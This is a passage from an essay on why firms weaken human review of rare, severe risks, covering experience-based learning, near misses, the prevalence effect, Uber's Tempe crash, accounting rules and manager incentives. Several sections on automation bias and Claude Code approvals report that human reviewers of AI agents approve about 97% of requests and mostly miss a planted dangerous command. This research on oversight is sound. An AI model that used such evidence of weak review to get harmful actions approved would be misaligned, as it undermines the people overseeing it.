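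Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, compared the two ways of learning directly. They gave 100 students in Haifa choices between gambles for small sums of real money. Half of the students read the odds. The others could press two buttons as often as they liked, at no cost, before choosing which one to play for money. One of the six problems was again a sure loss of 3 against a 10% chance of losing 32. Of the students who had read the odds, 64% took the sure loss, but only 28% of those who had pressed the buttons did. (Each figure comes from 25 students, so the exact size of the difference is uncertain.)

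Most students stopped sampling early, after a median of 15 presses across both buttons. In small samples, a rare event usually turns up less often than its true rate, and often not at all. Twelve of the 25 students saw the large loss less often than its odds implied, and all twelve chose the gamble, compared with six of the other thirteen. Recent outcomes also mattered more than early ones. Across all the problems, the second half of a student's presses predicted 75% of final choices, and the first half predicted 59%.

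Fox and Hadar (2006), in *Decisions from experience = sampling error + prospect theory*, argued that this result comes mostly from what the students happened to sample. A student who never sees the large loss has good reason to think the button carries no risk. They reanalysed the original data and ran a similar experiment with 46 students, who also estimated the odds after sampling. These estimates closely matched what the students had seen, with a median correlation of 0.97. Prospect theory's predictions were contradicted by 60% of choices when Fox and Hadar calculated them from the true odds, but 63% of choices agreed with the predictions when they used the students' own estimates.

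This criticism supports prospect theory but offers less reassurance to organisations, because a manager with ten years without a failure has an even smaller sample than those students had and cannot choose to draw more. If sampling error is the whole explanation, though, telling managers the true odds should be enough to correct the problem.

Barron and Yechiam's experiments suggest that people may accept a rare risk even when they overestimate its probability. In the first experiment, 24 students each chose 100 times between a sure loss of 3 points and a 15% chance of losing 20, which has the same average loss. After each choice they saw the results of both options. Barron and Yechiam had picked a sequence with exactly 15 large losses, so nobody had an unusually lucky sample. The students chose the gamble in 74% of rounds. During the second half they also estimated the chance of a large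 loss on the next round. Their average estimate was 27%, when the actual rate so far had been about 16%, yet they gambled in 80% of those rounds.

A willingness to gamble to avoid losses could explain part of that, but 40 students in a second experiment, which also included gains, made risky choices at similar rates. The students' choices seem to have depended on the latest outcome. In the first experiment, they gambled in 77% of rounds after a harmless result and 56% of rounds after a large loss. A person can therefore overstate a risk when asked about it and still act as if it were small.

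Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, also argue that the effect goes beyond sampling error. Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, describe systematic differences between learning from description and learning from experience, using a data set that covers 28 publications. But *Information asymmetry in decision from description versus decision from experience* objects that most of the data compare one way of describing odds with minor variations on one sampling design. In these comparisons, people who sample also know less than people who read the odds, so the difference may partly reflect what people know rather than how they learned it.

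The conditions in these experiments also differ greatly from those in a company. The participants were mostly students playing for small sums, and the rare events typically occurred 10% to 20% of the time, far more often than severe failures do. The experiments make it plausible that managers who learn from years without a failure will neglect severe failures, but they cannot establish the size of the effect.

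### What a budget meeting resembles

A manager deciding on next year's budget usually has both a description of the risk, such as a report that puts the chance of a severe failure at 2%, and the experience of several years without one. Researchers have tested this combination by letting people read the odds and then choose repeatedly with feedback. When offered a sure loss of 1 or a 1-in-20 chance of losing 20, people tend to prefer the sure loss at first, but they switch to the gamble after fewer than five rounds of feedback.

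A yearly budget review is a lot like that. When a firm first considers a safeguard, perhaps after a consultant's presentation about another firm's failure, the description is fresh and the firm may well overspend. By the fifth review, the reported risk is still 2%, but the reviewers have seen four or five years of salaries and no failures. Overweighting the risk is therefore a bigger concern when a firm decides whether to buy a safeguard than when it decides whether to keep one.

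Managers also have less reason to trust a stated probability than students in a laboratory, who could assume that the "10%" they read was true. A manager who reads "2%" may know that it came from two engineers and a spreadsheet, and that other engineers would have given a different number. The manager can be surer of the years without a failure, because they were observed rather than estimated.

### Near misses

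A near miss, an event that could have become a severe failure but did not, should interrupt this kind of learning. If a serious fault gets past the reviewers and only luck prevents harm, it is evidence about the risk in much the same way as a failure is. In the running example, it would favour the 2% risk over the 0.5% risk by about 4 to 1, provided that luck was equally likely to prevent harm in either case. That should offset the evidence from 91 clean years, but people often count a near miss as another clean year.

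NASA had many such warnings before it lost the shuttle Columbia in 2003 to damage from foam that struck it during launch. BYU News, in *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies*, reports that foam had struck the orbiter on at least seven earlier launches without causing a disaster.

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked participants, including students and NASA employees and contractors, to rate a project manager whose decisions ended in success, a near miss or failure. Participants gave the manager similar ratings after a success and a near miss, but significantly different ratings after a failure. Luck determined whether the manager had a near miss or a failure, so participants were rewarding managers for good luck.

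In a second set of studies, people who knew about a near miss chose a riskier option than people who did not. Dillon and Tinsley considered whether these participants had simply updated their estimate of the risk, as Benoît and Dubra's agent does. They concluded that the participants felt safer without necessarily lowering the probability they would have stated. This fits Barron and Yechiam's finding that the risks people take do not always match the odds they give.

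How people interpret a near miss seems to matter. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people made riskier decisions when they saw it as a disaster that did not occur, but became more willing to take precautions when they saw it as one that almost happened. Near-miss reporting is meant to encourage the second interpretation.

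Direct experience of a near miss may also encourage caution. Shum and Xin (2022), in *Time-Varying Risk Aversion?*, followed drivers through a mobile phone app and found that they drove more cautiously after a near-miss accident, cutting their use of highways by 43%. Unlike these drivers, a manager who learns of a near miss from a monthly report has not felt the danger and would not have suffered the crash. The manager may therefore respond more like Dillon and Tinsley's participants, although no study here compares the two.

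### Failures that show at once

Organisations can quickly learn that a cut was a mistake when it causes frequent harm. In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, but the Finance Sector Union said calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. In August the bank apologised, admitted it had not properly assessed whether it still needed the roles, and reversed the decision.

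The union deserves some of the credit, since it took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal, and a bank without a union might have taken longer. But the union had evidence to cite within weeks. Suppose a call centre receives 1,000 calls a day and a staff cut raises the share of callers who give up from 5% to 8%. The number who give up each day would rise from about 50 to about 80. Chance alone usually moves that number by about seven, so a supervisor would notice the rise on the first day.

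For harm of this kind, it is reasonable to cut staff first and restore them if things go wrong. A manager who has seen this work in the call centre may want to try it on the review team by suspending review for a year. Even if the team is well worth its cost and the annual risk of a severe failure without it is 2%, the trial has a 98% chance of ending without one. The manager will then have a successful pilot to show the board, but that result is only 1.015 times as likely if the true risk without the team is 0.5% as it is if the risk is 2%.

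## Why human review looks like waste and often works badly

Suspending review for a year would also bring an improvement everyone could see, because reviewers would no longer delay sound decisions. When severe faults are rare, nearly every decision a reviewer stops turns out to be sound, even if the reviewer is good at the job.

### The record of a good reviewer

Suppose one decision in 10,000 contains a severe fault, such as a payment of millions of dollars to the wrong account. Reviewers check every decision. They stop 70% of the severe faults, but also 1% of the sound decisions.

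| Per 10,000 decisions | Stopped | Let through |
|---|---|---|
| Severe faults | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Sound decisions | 100 | 9,899 |

The reviewers make about 100 needless stops for 0.7 real catches, so more than 99% of their interventions look like waste. In general, if *p* is the share of decisions with a severe fault, *c* the catch rate and *f* the share of sound decisions stopped by mistake, the justified share of stops is

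*pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Better reviewers would barely improve this figure. Even if they caught every severe fault, only 1% of their stops would be justified. For half of their stops to be justified at a catch rate of 70%, they could wrongly stop no more than one in 14,000 sound decisions.

Yet the team may be well worth the money. Each real catch comes with about 143 needless stops. If a needless stop costs $100 in delay and apologies, and reading a decision costs $2 in wages, catching one severe fault costs about $43,000, which is cheap if the fault would have lost the firm millions. But the firm will hear 143 complaints for each catch, and a manager who judges reviewers by how often they are right will think they are terrible.

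The organisation also cannot tell good reviewers from useless ones by their record. Someone who stopped 1% of decisions at random would average 100 stops per 10,000, compared with 100.7 for the good team. Even the good team has a 30% chance of missing the one severe fault, and if it did, every stop in its log would be a mistake.

The review team's record in the running example looks even worse. If the firm makes a million decisions a year and the team stops 1% of the sound ones, the team makes about 10,000 needless stops a year and prevents a severe failure once in 67 years.

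### Rare faults are easier to miss

So far we have treated the catch rate as fixed, but it tends to fall as faults become rarer. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for a tool in cluttered displays of overlapping, semi-transparent photographs. In most laboratory studies of this kind, the target appears often. When Wolfe and colleagues made it rare, people became much worse at finding it. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect, because prevalence is the share of cases that contain a target.

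Later work suggests that the effect is large. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets when targets appear in 10% of displays or fewer. It also cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for airport baggage screeners, although poor images and clever concealment may partly explain those rates.

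The most extensive data come from Airport Scanner, a smartphone game in which players search luggage for 78 illegal items. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* draws on millions of these searches. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Some of the rare items may have been harder to recognise, and players risked only their scores.

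A gap of that size would reverse the decision in the running example. A team that stopped 92% of serious faults would save an expected $3.7 million a year, well above its $2 million cost. A team that stopped 27% would save $1.1 million, so the firm should cut it. A manager who tested the reviewers on a batch with many faults might measure 92% and then get 27% in daily work.

People who rarely find anything appear to search for less time and to need more evidence before they report a target. Rarity typically lowers both correct detections and false alarms (Cox, 2026, *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*). The drop in false alarms can make a team look better even as it misses more faults. Suppose the reviewers above become less vigilant, catching 30% of severe faults and stopping 0.3% of sound decisions. Needless stops fall from 100 to 30 per 10,000, and the justified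 share of stops rises slightly, from 0.7% to 1%. The manager sees faster processing and fewer complaints, but the chance that a severe fault gets through has more than doubled.

Some of these misses are probably slips. In one experiment, people who could correct their last answer caught many of their own mistakes, so rarity may cause fewer misses where reviewers can change a decision. Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* puts the miss rate in breast cancer screening at 20% to 30%, and suggests rarity might account for about half of the missed cancers. It adds that people have little voluntary control over the effect, so telling them the search is important does not help much.

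Several of the obvious remedies for missing rare targets do not work. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to improve detection, including having people search in pairs and forcing them to respond more slowly. Only inserting bursts of frequent targets and telling people how they had done worked, and it also produced more false alarms.

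All of these experiments involve looking at pictures. Checking a benefit claim or a computer command requires reasoning as well, and a reviewer may have a checklist that makes it harder to stop early. The effect probably runs in the same direction for these tasks, but the percentages may differ.

### Trusting a system that is usually right

Reviewers of an automated system face a further difficulty called automation bias, the tendency to accept an answer because a machine produced it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, gives an example in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). In the study it cites, 27 radiologists each read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, whatever their level of experience.

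People may also stop watching a system closely, a problem known as automation complacency. *Another potential AI problem* (Crosman, June 2026) reported that bank leaders were starting to worry about this because their staff review AI models that are right most of the time. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) uses the term "calibration debt" for the growing gap between how much people rely on a system and how much they have good reason to. Each satisfactory result encourages more reliance, and severe failures may be too rare to correct it. The paper offers this framework without new data, but it is consistent with the experiments on learning from experience described earlier.

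Coding agents provide data on how this reliance develops. Anthropic's Claude Code writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. Until August 2026 it asked users by default to approve each action, though they could turn this off. In February 2026 Anthropic published *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, a study of how people used it. New users let the agent run without any approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

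This increase may not reflect carelessness, since experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a switch from approving every step to stepping in when something went wrong. The company also notes that some users may have been adjusting the default to suit themselves. People who reach 750 sessions are also a selected group, since anyone who had a bad experience early on may have left. Still, stepping in works best when the user can spot an error in time, and a command that deletes a database does its damage immediately.

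Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gives more direct evidence. Users approved 97% of the agent's requests, which the company takes as a sign that many were clicking without reading. The approval rate alone is weak evidence of this, because a perfect reviewer would also approve nearly all requests if nearly all were safe. But the company also hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring, and partway through each session it replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of the testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

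These testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing the approvals with an automated check. But even if the true rate were three times as high, it would still be below the 50% that the review team in the running example needs to pay for itself.

### A test car in Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

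Until the autumn of 2017, each Uber test car carried two people. One sat in the driver's seat, ready to take over, and the other noted unusual events on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet that simplified the note-taking, and assigned both jobs to the person in the driver's seat. Uber told the NTSB that this allowed it to run more test cars. Keeping a second person in each car had therefore meant paying a salary and giving up the chance to use that person in another car.

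Uber had weakened other safeguards too. The car was a Volvo with its own emergency braking, which Uber disabled during tests because the Volvo's radar might interfere with Uber's. Uber's software could also brake in an emergency, but its designers made it wait one second first because they worried that false alarms could cause violent braking. The software gave the operator no warning during that second. If the braking it was allowed to use could no longer prevent a collision when the second was over, the software sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently.

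The sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, it discarded the record of her movements, so it could not predict that she was crossing. It recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, waited one second, and sounded the alert with 0.2 seconds left. The car hit her at 39 miles per hour.

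The operator's phone was streaming a television programme, and she had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards it. She looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and prevent the collision.

Uber could have discovered that operators were not watching the road, because a camera in the car recorded them. But managers did not check the recordings often, and usually did so only after someone had reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they identified 18 operators who had broken the rule against using phones. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had looked at recordings of this operator before the crash.

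By then Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. Even if all those trips had been harmless, the risk of death per trip could still have been as high as about 1 in 17,000, by the rule of three. That many uneventful trips would also make it hard for anyone in the driver's seat to stay alert.

A second person might not have prevented the crash. That person's main task had been to take notes, and the NTSB concluded only that removing the position took away a layer of protection and gave the remaining operator more to do. Still, the operator would have found it difficult to watch television for long beside a colleague. The bigger mistake was relying on one person's attention, and barely checking it, after disabling one braking system and delaying the other.

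After the crash, Uber put two people in each car again and monitored their attention in real time. It changed the frequency of its own radar so that Volvo's braking could stay on, and it removed the one-second wait. It reported no increase in false alarms, but it was now testing at no more than 25 miles per hour instead of 45, and the wait may have been more useful at the higher speed. These changes took money or testing time but required no new technology.

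### The case for removing review

The operator in Tempe gave reassurance but little protection, and some critics think human oversight usually does the same. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 policy documents from around the world that require or recommend such oversight. He argues that, according to most research, people cannot do the tasks these policies assign them, such as noticing when an algorithm is wrong.

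Green's second objection is that a weak reviewer may be worse than none, because a requirement for human oversight can make a flawed system acceptable to people who would otherwise have rejected it. Officials adopt the algorithm because a person will check it, and when it does harm, the agency and the supplier can blame that person.

The running example can show when that would be true. Suppose a team has a catch rate of *c*, and its presence persuades the firm to automate more, which multiplies the yearly probability of a serious fault by *k*. The probability of a severe failure is then *k*(1 − *c*) times what it would have been without the team. It is higher with the team than without it if

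*k* > 1 / (1 − *c*).

A team that catches 75% of serious faults reduces the risk unless the firm quadruples its exposure. If the team catches only 25%, risk rises once exposure grows by more than a third, and at 13.6%, the rate for Anthropic's testers, it rises once exposure grows by 16%. The reviewers also cost money, and their needless stops cost more.

The EDPS adds several reasons why review may fail even if the reviewers are capable. Organisations often assume that a system will hand difficult cases to a person, but it may have no mechanism for recognising them. They also assume that reviewers have the authority to overrule the system, when they may not. In 2020 the English exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm that gave about 40% of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Its external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied. Police officers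 in Durham did have the final say over a tool that predicted reoffending, but they frequently followed its predictions.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) similarly warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that poorly designed oversight can create an illusion of control by making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it. They add that reviewers can introduce errors by overruling correct decisions.

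This argument is serious and justifies cutting some review teams, but it is less convincing when applied to all of them. Much of the evidence comes from badly designed oversight, such as a long series of nearly identical requests or a committee without powers. Claude Code's users refused only 3% of requests to carry out an action, but they rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval. Plans may deserve rejection more often, and a rejected plan is not necessarily dangerous. Still, the same people evidently can scrutinise a proposal when they have something substantial to judge.

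### The risk that remains

If a team catches few faults, that is a reason to stop paying for it, but it doesn't show that the faults are rare or harmless. In the running example, cutting the team that catches 25% of faults leaves the firm $1 million a year better off, but other choices would save more.

| Choice (hypothetical figures) | Yearly cost of safeguards | Expected loss per year | Total |
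|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the weak team | $2m | $3m | $5m |
| Cut the team and change nothing else | none | $4m | $4m |
| Spend $0.5m more and raise the catch rate to 75% | $2.5m | $1m | $3.5m |
| Cut the team and buy automatic limits that halve the largest loss | $1m | $2m | $3m |

A manager who compares only the first two rows will cut the team and stop there. Considering the other rows means asking what else could limit the loss, and the person who proposed the cut may have no reason to ask.

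The discovery also affects whether the firm should use the system at all. Suppose automation saves $3.5 million a year over doing the work by hand, and the firm approved it on the assumption that reviewers would catch 75% of serious faults for $2 million a year. Review and failures would then cost $3 million a year, leaving a gain of $0.5 million. If the reviewers actually catch 25%, the firm has been losing an expected $1.5 million a year. Cutting them reduces the expected loss to $0.5 million, but the firm would still be better off doing the work by hand unless it finds a safeguard that works. An organisation that relied on its reviewers to justify a system therefore has to reconsider its approval of that system if it decides the reviewers are useless.

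Green reaches a similar conclusion about governments. He writes that simply abandoning human oversight would be wrong because it would leave agencies dependent on algorithms alone. He would instead require an agency to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The agency could use the algorithm only after the public had reviewed and approved that justification. This would be slow, and a company deciding how to check its payments has no obvious equivalent to public approval. But a company could also be required to produce evidence, for instance by planting known faults and measuring how many its reviewers catch.

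Organisations could also give reviewers fewer decisions. Suppose an automatic filter picks out the 200 of 10,000 decisions it rates riskiest, and these include the severe fault 80% of the time. With the same error rates as before, reviewers who see only these 200 make two needless stops instead of 100 and catch, on average, 0.56 severe faults instead of 0.7. Faults are also 40 times as common among the decisions they see, which should help them stay alert. If the rarity of faults had already pushed the full review's catch rate below 56%, the smaller review would catch more faults while checking only 2% of the decisions.

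The weakness is that no person sees the other 9,800 decisions. If the filter misses the same kinds of error as the system, it will let through the faults that most need a reviewer, much as CrowdStrike's tests all missed the same error. Anthropic has adopted a version of this arrangement for Claude Code, in which an automated check now handles most actions, but the company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

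## How accounts, pay and liability favour the cut

Suppose the firm in the running example plants faults in its system and finds that its reviewers catch 75% of them. The review team costs $2 million a year and saves an expected $3 million, so the firm should keep it. The manager who decides may still benefit from cutting it. Published accounts include the reviewers' salaries but leave out the risk, the manager's pay probably depends on those accounts, and people outside the firm may bear much of the cost of a severe failure.

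### What reaches the accounts

A company deducts salaries from its profit in the year its staff do the work. In the many countries that use international accounting standards, it can deduct a loss that has not happened yet only if it meets three conditions in the IFRS Foundation's *IAS 37 Provisions, Contingent Liabilities and Contingent Assets*. A past event must have left the company with an obligation, payment must be more likely than not, and the company must be able to estimate the sum reliably. If a past event has created a possible obligation that does not meet these conditions, the company describes it in the notes to the accounts, unless the chance of having to pay is remote.

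Under IAS 37, a company does not have to book or disclose the cost of a severe failure that might happen next year, because nothing has yet happened that would oblige it to pay anyone. The standard contrasts a company that has unlawfully damaged the environment, which must book the cost of cleaning up, with one that will need to fit smoke filters in a factory. The second company books nothing, since it could still avoid the expense by changing how the factory operates. Even if the standard did not require a past event, a 2% chance of failure is far below the one-half threshold for booking a cost, and most accountants would probably call it remote, which would exempt it from disclosure.

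American rules lead to the same result. They are now part of a standard called ASC 450, which grew out of a 1975 standard, FAS 5. Above the Law's *Inside Straight* (2011) explains that FAS 5 required a company to disclose a loss that was reasonably possible, and to book it if it was probable and the company could estimate it. FAS 5 defines these terms without percentages. The extracts in *AU Section 337B*, from the American audit regulator (the PCAOB), define "probable" as likely, "remote" as having a slight chance, and "reasonably possible" as everything in between.

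| | IAS 37 | ASC 450 |
|---|---|---|
| The company books a loss if | a past event has created an obligation, payment is more likely than not, and a reliable estimate exists | the loss is probable and the company can reasonably estimate it |
| It discloses a possible loss if | a past event may have created an obligation and the chance of payment is more than remote | the loss is at least reasonably possible |
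| A 2% yearly risk of a future failure | normally neither | normally neither |
| The review team's salaries | an expense every year | an expense every year |

These rules can also keep a loss out of the accounts after the harm has begun. Under FAS 5, a company records a loss from a claim that hasn't been made only if somebody will probably make it, according to Governance Intelligence's *New look costs*. When DuPont decided against its incinerator in 1984, nobody had yet sued. If its managers put the chance of having to pay below 19%, as Shapira and Zingales argue, the rule did not require them to record anything. Companies also dislike admitting that they expect to lose a lawsuit, because this encourages the other side to ask for more.

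The standards treat frequent small losses differently. Under IAS 37, a company that sells thousands of products with a warranty must consider all the likely repairs together and book their expected cost. In the standard's example, 75% of the products have no defects, 20% have minor ones and 5% have major ones. Repairs would cost 1 million if every product had a minor defect and 4 million if every product had a major one, so the company books 20% of 1 million plus 5% of 4 million, or 400,000.

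A company that expects $4 million of warranty repairs on goods it has sold deducts $4 million from its profit. A company with a 2% chance of losing $200 million has the same expected loss but deducts nothing. Automation can move a business from the first position towards the second. In an office where software makes a million decisions a year, the cost of ordinary errors enters the accounts as staff correct them, but the cost of a rare fault enters only after it occurs.

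Under the accounting rules, cutting the review team raises reported profit by $2 million in any year without a severe failure. If the firm instead deducted its expected loss every year, the cut would save $2 million in salaries but add $3 million to that deduction, so reported profit would fall by $1 million.

### Why the rules leave the risk out

Before 1975, an American company that carried no insurance could record a yearly charge for the risks it bore itself, as Jorgensen and Mano recount in *FASB Statement No. 5*. The accounting standard FAS 5 then prohibited this. Critics of the practice had argued that accidents do not build up gradually, so a year without an accident contains no loss to record.

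There is a good case for the prohibition. Investors need figures they can check, and nobody can easily check whether a risk is 2% or 0.2%. A manager who could choose the number could overstate it in good years and reduce it in bad ones to make profit look steadier. Booking a charge also doesn't make anyone safer. Deloitte's *Loss Contingencies and Commitments* quotes a passage in the American standard stating that an entry on the balance sheet has no effect on the consequences of going without insurance or spare cash.

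That is true for the company as a whole, but the entry could still affect a manager's decision. A manager whose bonus depends on reported profit gains from cutting the team under the present rules, but would lose from it if the accounts included the expected loss. The rules create a similar bias against insurance, because a company that buys it reports the premium every year, while an uninsured company reports no cost until it suffers a loss.

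Accounting standards govern only published accounts, so a firm can use other figures for its own decisions. It could deduct an expected loss when comparing the performance of its divisions, though not in its annual report. Listed companies also describe their main risks in their securities filings, but these descriptions do not reduce published profit. Although the standards do not force anyone to make a bad cut, they make one look good to people who rely on published profit, including investors, lenders and many of the firm's managers.

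### Paying for the task that can be measured

A bonus based on profit rewards a manager for lowering costs, which the firm can measure, but not for keeping reviewers alert, which it can hardly measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) study jobs that combine such tasks in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. One example is the debate over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and anything else the tests left out. Another is a factory worker who is paid per item and takes poor care of the machine. Like the machine's condition, the quality of a review team can decline for a long time without affecting output.

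In the simplest version of the model, an employee divides effort between a measured task, *t*₁, and an unmeasured one, *t*₂. The employer pays

wage = α*x* + β,

where *x* is measured performance (the effort on the first task plus some random error), β is a fixed salary, and α is the strength of the bonus. The employer's best choice of α is a positive number multiplied by

*B*₁ − *B*₂ × (*C*₁₂ / *C*₂₂).

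*B*₁ and *B*₂ are what the employer gains from a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks, respectively. *C*₂₂ is how quickly extra effort on the unmeasured task becomes more burdensome to the employee. *C*₁₂ is how much more burdensome extra effort on one task becomes as the employee works harder on the other. When the tasks compete for the same hours, *C*₁₂ is positive, and a bonus for the measured task draws effort away from the unmeasured one. The bonus should then be weaker the more valuable the unmeasured task is. Setting the bonus rate α to zero can be best even when the employer measures the measured task perfectly.

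Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a stronger result for a special case, in which the employee can move effort freely between the tasks and the job is worthless unless some effort goes into the unmeasured one. In that case any bonus, however small, leads the employee to abandon the unmeasured task, so the employer should pay a fixed wage. The proof assumes that people do some work willingly and will divide it as their employer asks unless they have a financial reason not to.

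Few employees are motivated only by pay. Many reviewers and engineers want to do a good job whatever their bonus depends on, and a manager who fears a disaster may protect them. Still, pay at American fast-food chains fits the theory. Franchisees kept at least 90% of sales, while managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically got no explicit bonus for sales or profit. A franchisee has reason to protect the restaurant's long-term value because they own it, whereas an employed manager with a large sales bonus might run the restaurant down. This evidence comes from restaurants, so it supports the general mechanism but does not show how often that mechanism leads firms to cut review.

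### A manager who stays five years

A manager who cuts the review team and leaves after five years can show $10 million of savings. The chance that no severe failure occurs in that time is 90% (0.98⁵), only about seven percentage points lower than the 97.5% chance with the team in place. Over the same five years, the firm saves $10 million but its expected losses rise by $15 million.

If the manager's bonus is 5% of the savings, the manager receives $500,000 over the five years. Dividing that by the seven-percentage-point increase in the chance of a failure gives about $7 million. The cut is therefore worth it to the manager unless a failure would cost them personally more than $7 million in lost pay, penalties and future earnings. Few managers have that much to lose. Without the bonus, the manager would gain nothing directly from the cut, and even a modest fear of blame would be a reason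 to keep the team.

A longer stay would make the manager more careful, because a severe failure would be more likely to happen during it. But without the team, a severe failure happens once in 50 years on average, so even a manager who stayed for 20 years would have a 67% chance of never seeing one. If the firm promotes people for cutting costs, the prospect of promotion gives the manager much the same incentive as a bonus.

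Holmstrom and Milgrom also find that, in their model, the employer does best to give the measurable tasks to one person and the rest to another, and to offer strong bonuses only to the first. A firm could apply this by taking the review budget away from the manager who has to meet a cost target. But the new owner of that budget would need enough authority to defend it.

In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue that AI developers often lack such an arrangement. They describe companies whose internal targets reward releases and growth while safety reviewers have no power to stop a launch. One of their comparisons is with Boeing, which suppressed many safety activities for a new subsystem on its 737 MAX because of business pressure. Boeing told regulators that the subsystem had worked well on a military aircraft, but the MAX version differed in important ways that pilots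 did not know about, and fatal accidents followed.

A test by Silicon Valley Bank's risk department showed that rising interest rates would hurt the bank's bond portfolio. According to Kroll and colleagues, the department responded by changing core assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, as rates rose, the bank sold bonds at a loss, which set off the run that destroyed it. Kroll and colleagues' cases illustrate how incentives can defeat a safeguard, but they were chosen because they ended badly, so they cannot show how much the incentives raised the risk.

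### Meeting a profit forecast

Ordinary injuries are common enough to count, so data on them allow a better test. The incentive here comes from stock analysts' forecasts of companies' quarterly profits. Missing a forecast can be expensive. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017) reports that eBay's shares fell 22% after its profit for the last quarter of 2004 was one cent per share below the forecast. A manager who expects to fall slightly short can close the gap by making staff work faster or by cutting expenses such as training and supervision.

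Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, examined whether companies meet earnings forecasts at the expense of their workers' safety. They matched injury records from American workplaces with the accounts of the companies that owned them. The data cover 868 firms from 2002 to 2011, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings*. Caskey and Ozel focused on firms that met the forecast or beat it by no more than two cents a share, since these were the most likely to have strained to meet it. Injury rates in these firms were 5% to 15% higher than in firms that missed the forecast or beat it by more, after allowing for several other differences.

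The median rate was 4.24 injuries per 100 employees in the firms that just reached their forecasts and 3.69 in the others. At the lower rate, a workplace with 145 employees would have about five injuries a year. A 12% increase, the figure in Caskey and Ozel's summary, would add about two injuries every three years, which the manager could easily attribute to bad luck. Caskey and Ozel could detect the pattern because they had more than 35,000 yearly records.

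They also looked at how pressure might lead to injuries. Among firms that only just met their forecasts, injuries were higher where each employee produced more, with 10% more output per employee associated with about 1% more injuries. Injuries were also higher where firms had made unusual cuts to discretionary spending. Companies do not report safety spending separately, so this measure includes many expenses unrelated to safety.

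The study cannot prove that the forecasts caused the injuries, because companies did not land just above their forecasts at random. A company that drives its factories hard may narrowly meet its targets and injure more people even if no analyst follows it. But the association was weaker in heavily unionised industries, in states where injuries add more to a firm's insurance costs, and among firms that depend on government contracts, which they can lose over a poor safety record. One would expect this pattern if managers trade safety for profit, but do so less when injuries cost the firm more.

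It is harder to tell whether these managers were making a mistake, because the data fit two accounts. Caskey and Ozel, in their summary for the CLS Blue Sky Blog, describe managers and workers who lose sight of safety while concentrating on a target. In Magelssen (2017), *Managers may compromise safety due to earnings expectations, study says*, Ozel also says that managers might sometimes decide that risking injuries is in their investors' interest.

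### When more analysts are watching

Analysts may also protect workers. In *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?*, Bradley, Mao and Zhang (2018) used injury records from the same programme and found fewer injuries in companies that more analysts followed. Moving from the lower to the upper quartile of coverage was associated with 1.27 fewer injuries per 100 full-time workers, or 16% of the average. They suggest that analysts monitor safety because a bad record can reduce a company's value, and that questions about it are more likely when more analysts follow the company.

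Large, well-run companies might both attract analysts and have safer factories, so Bradley and colleagues looked for changes in analyst coverage that were unrelated to the companies themselves. They found 16 cases in which a brokerage closed or merged with another and its analysts stopped following some companies. Injury rates at those companies' workplaces then rose by about 2.7 per 100 workers, or 33%, compared with similar workplaces.

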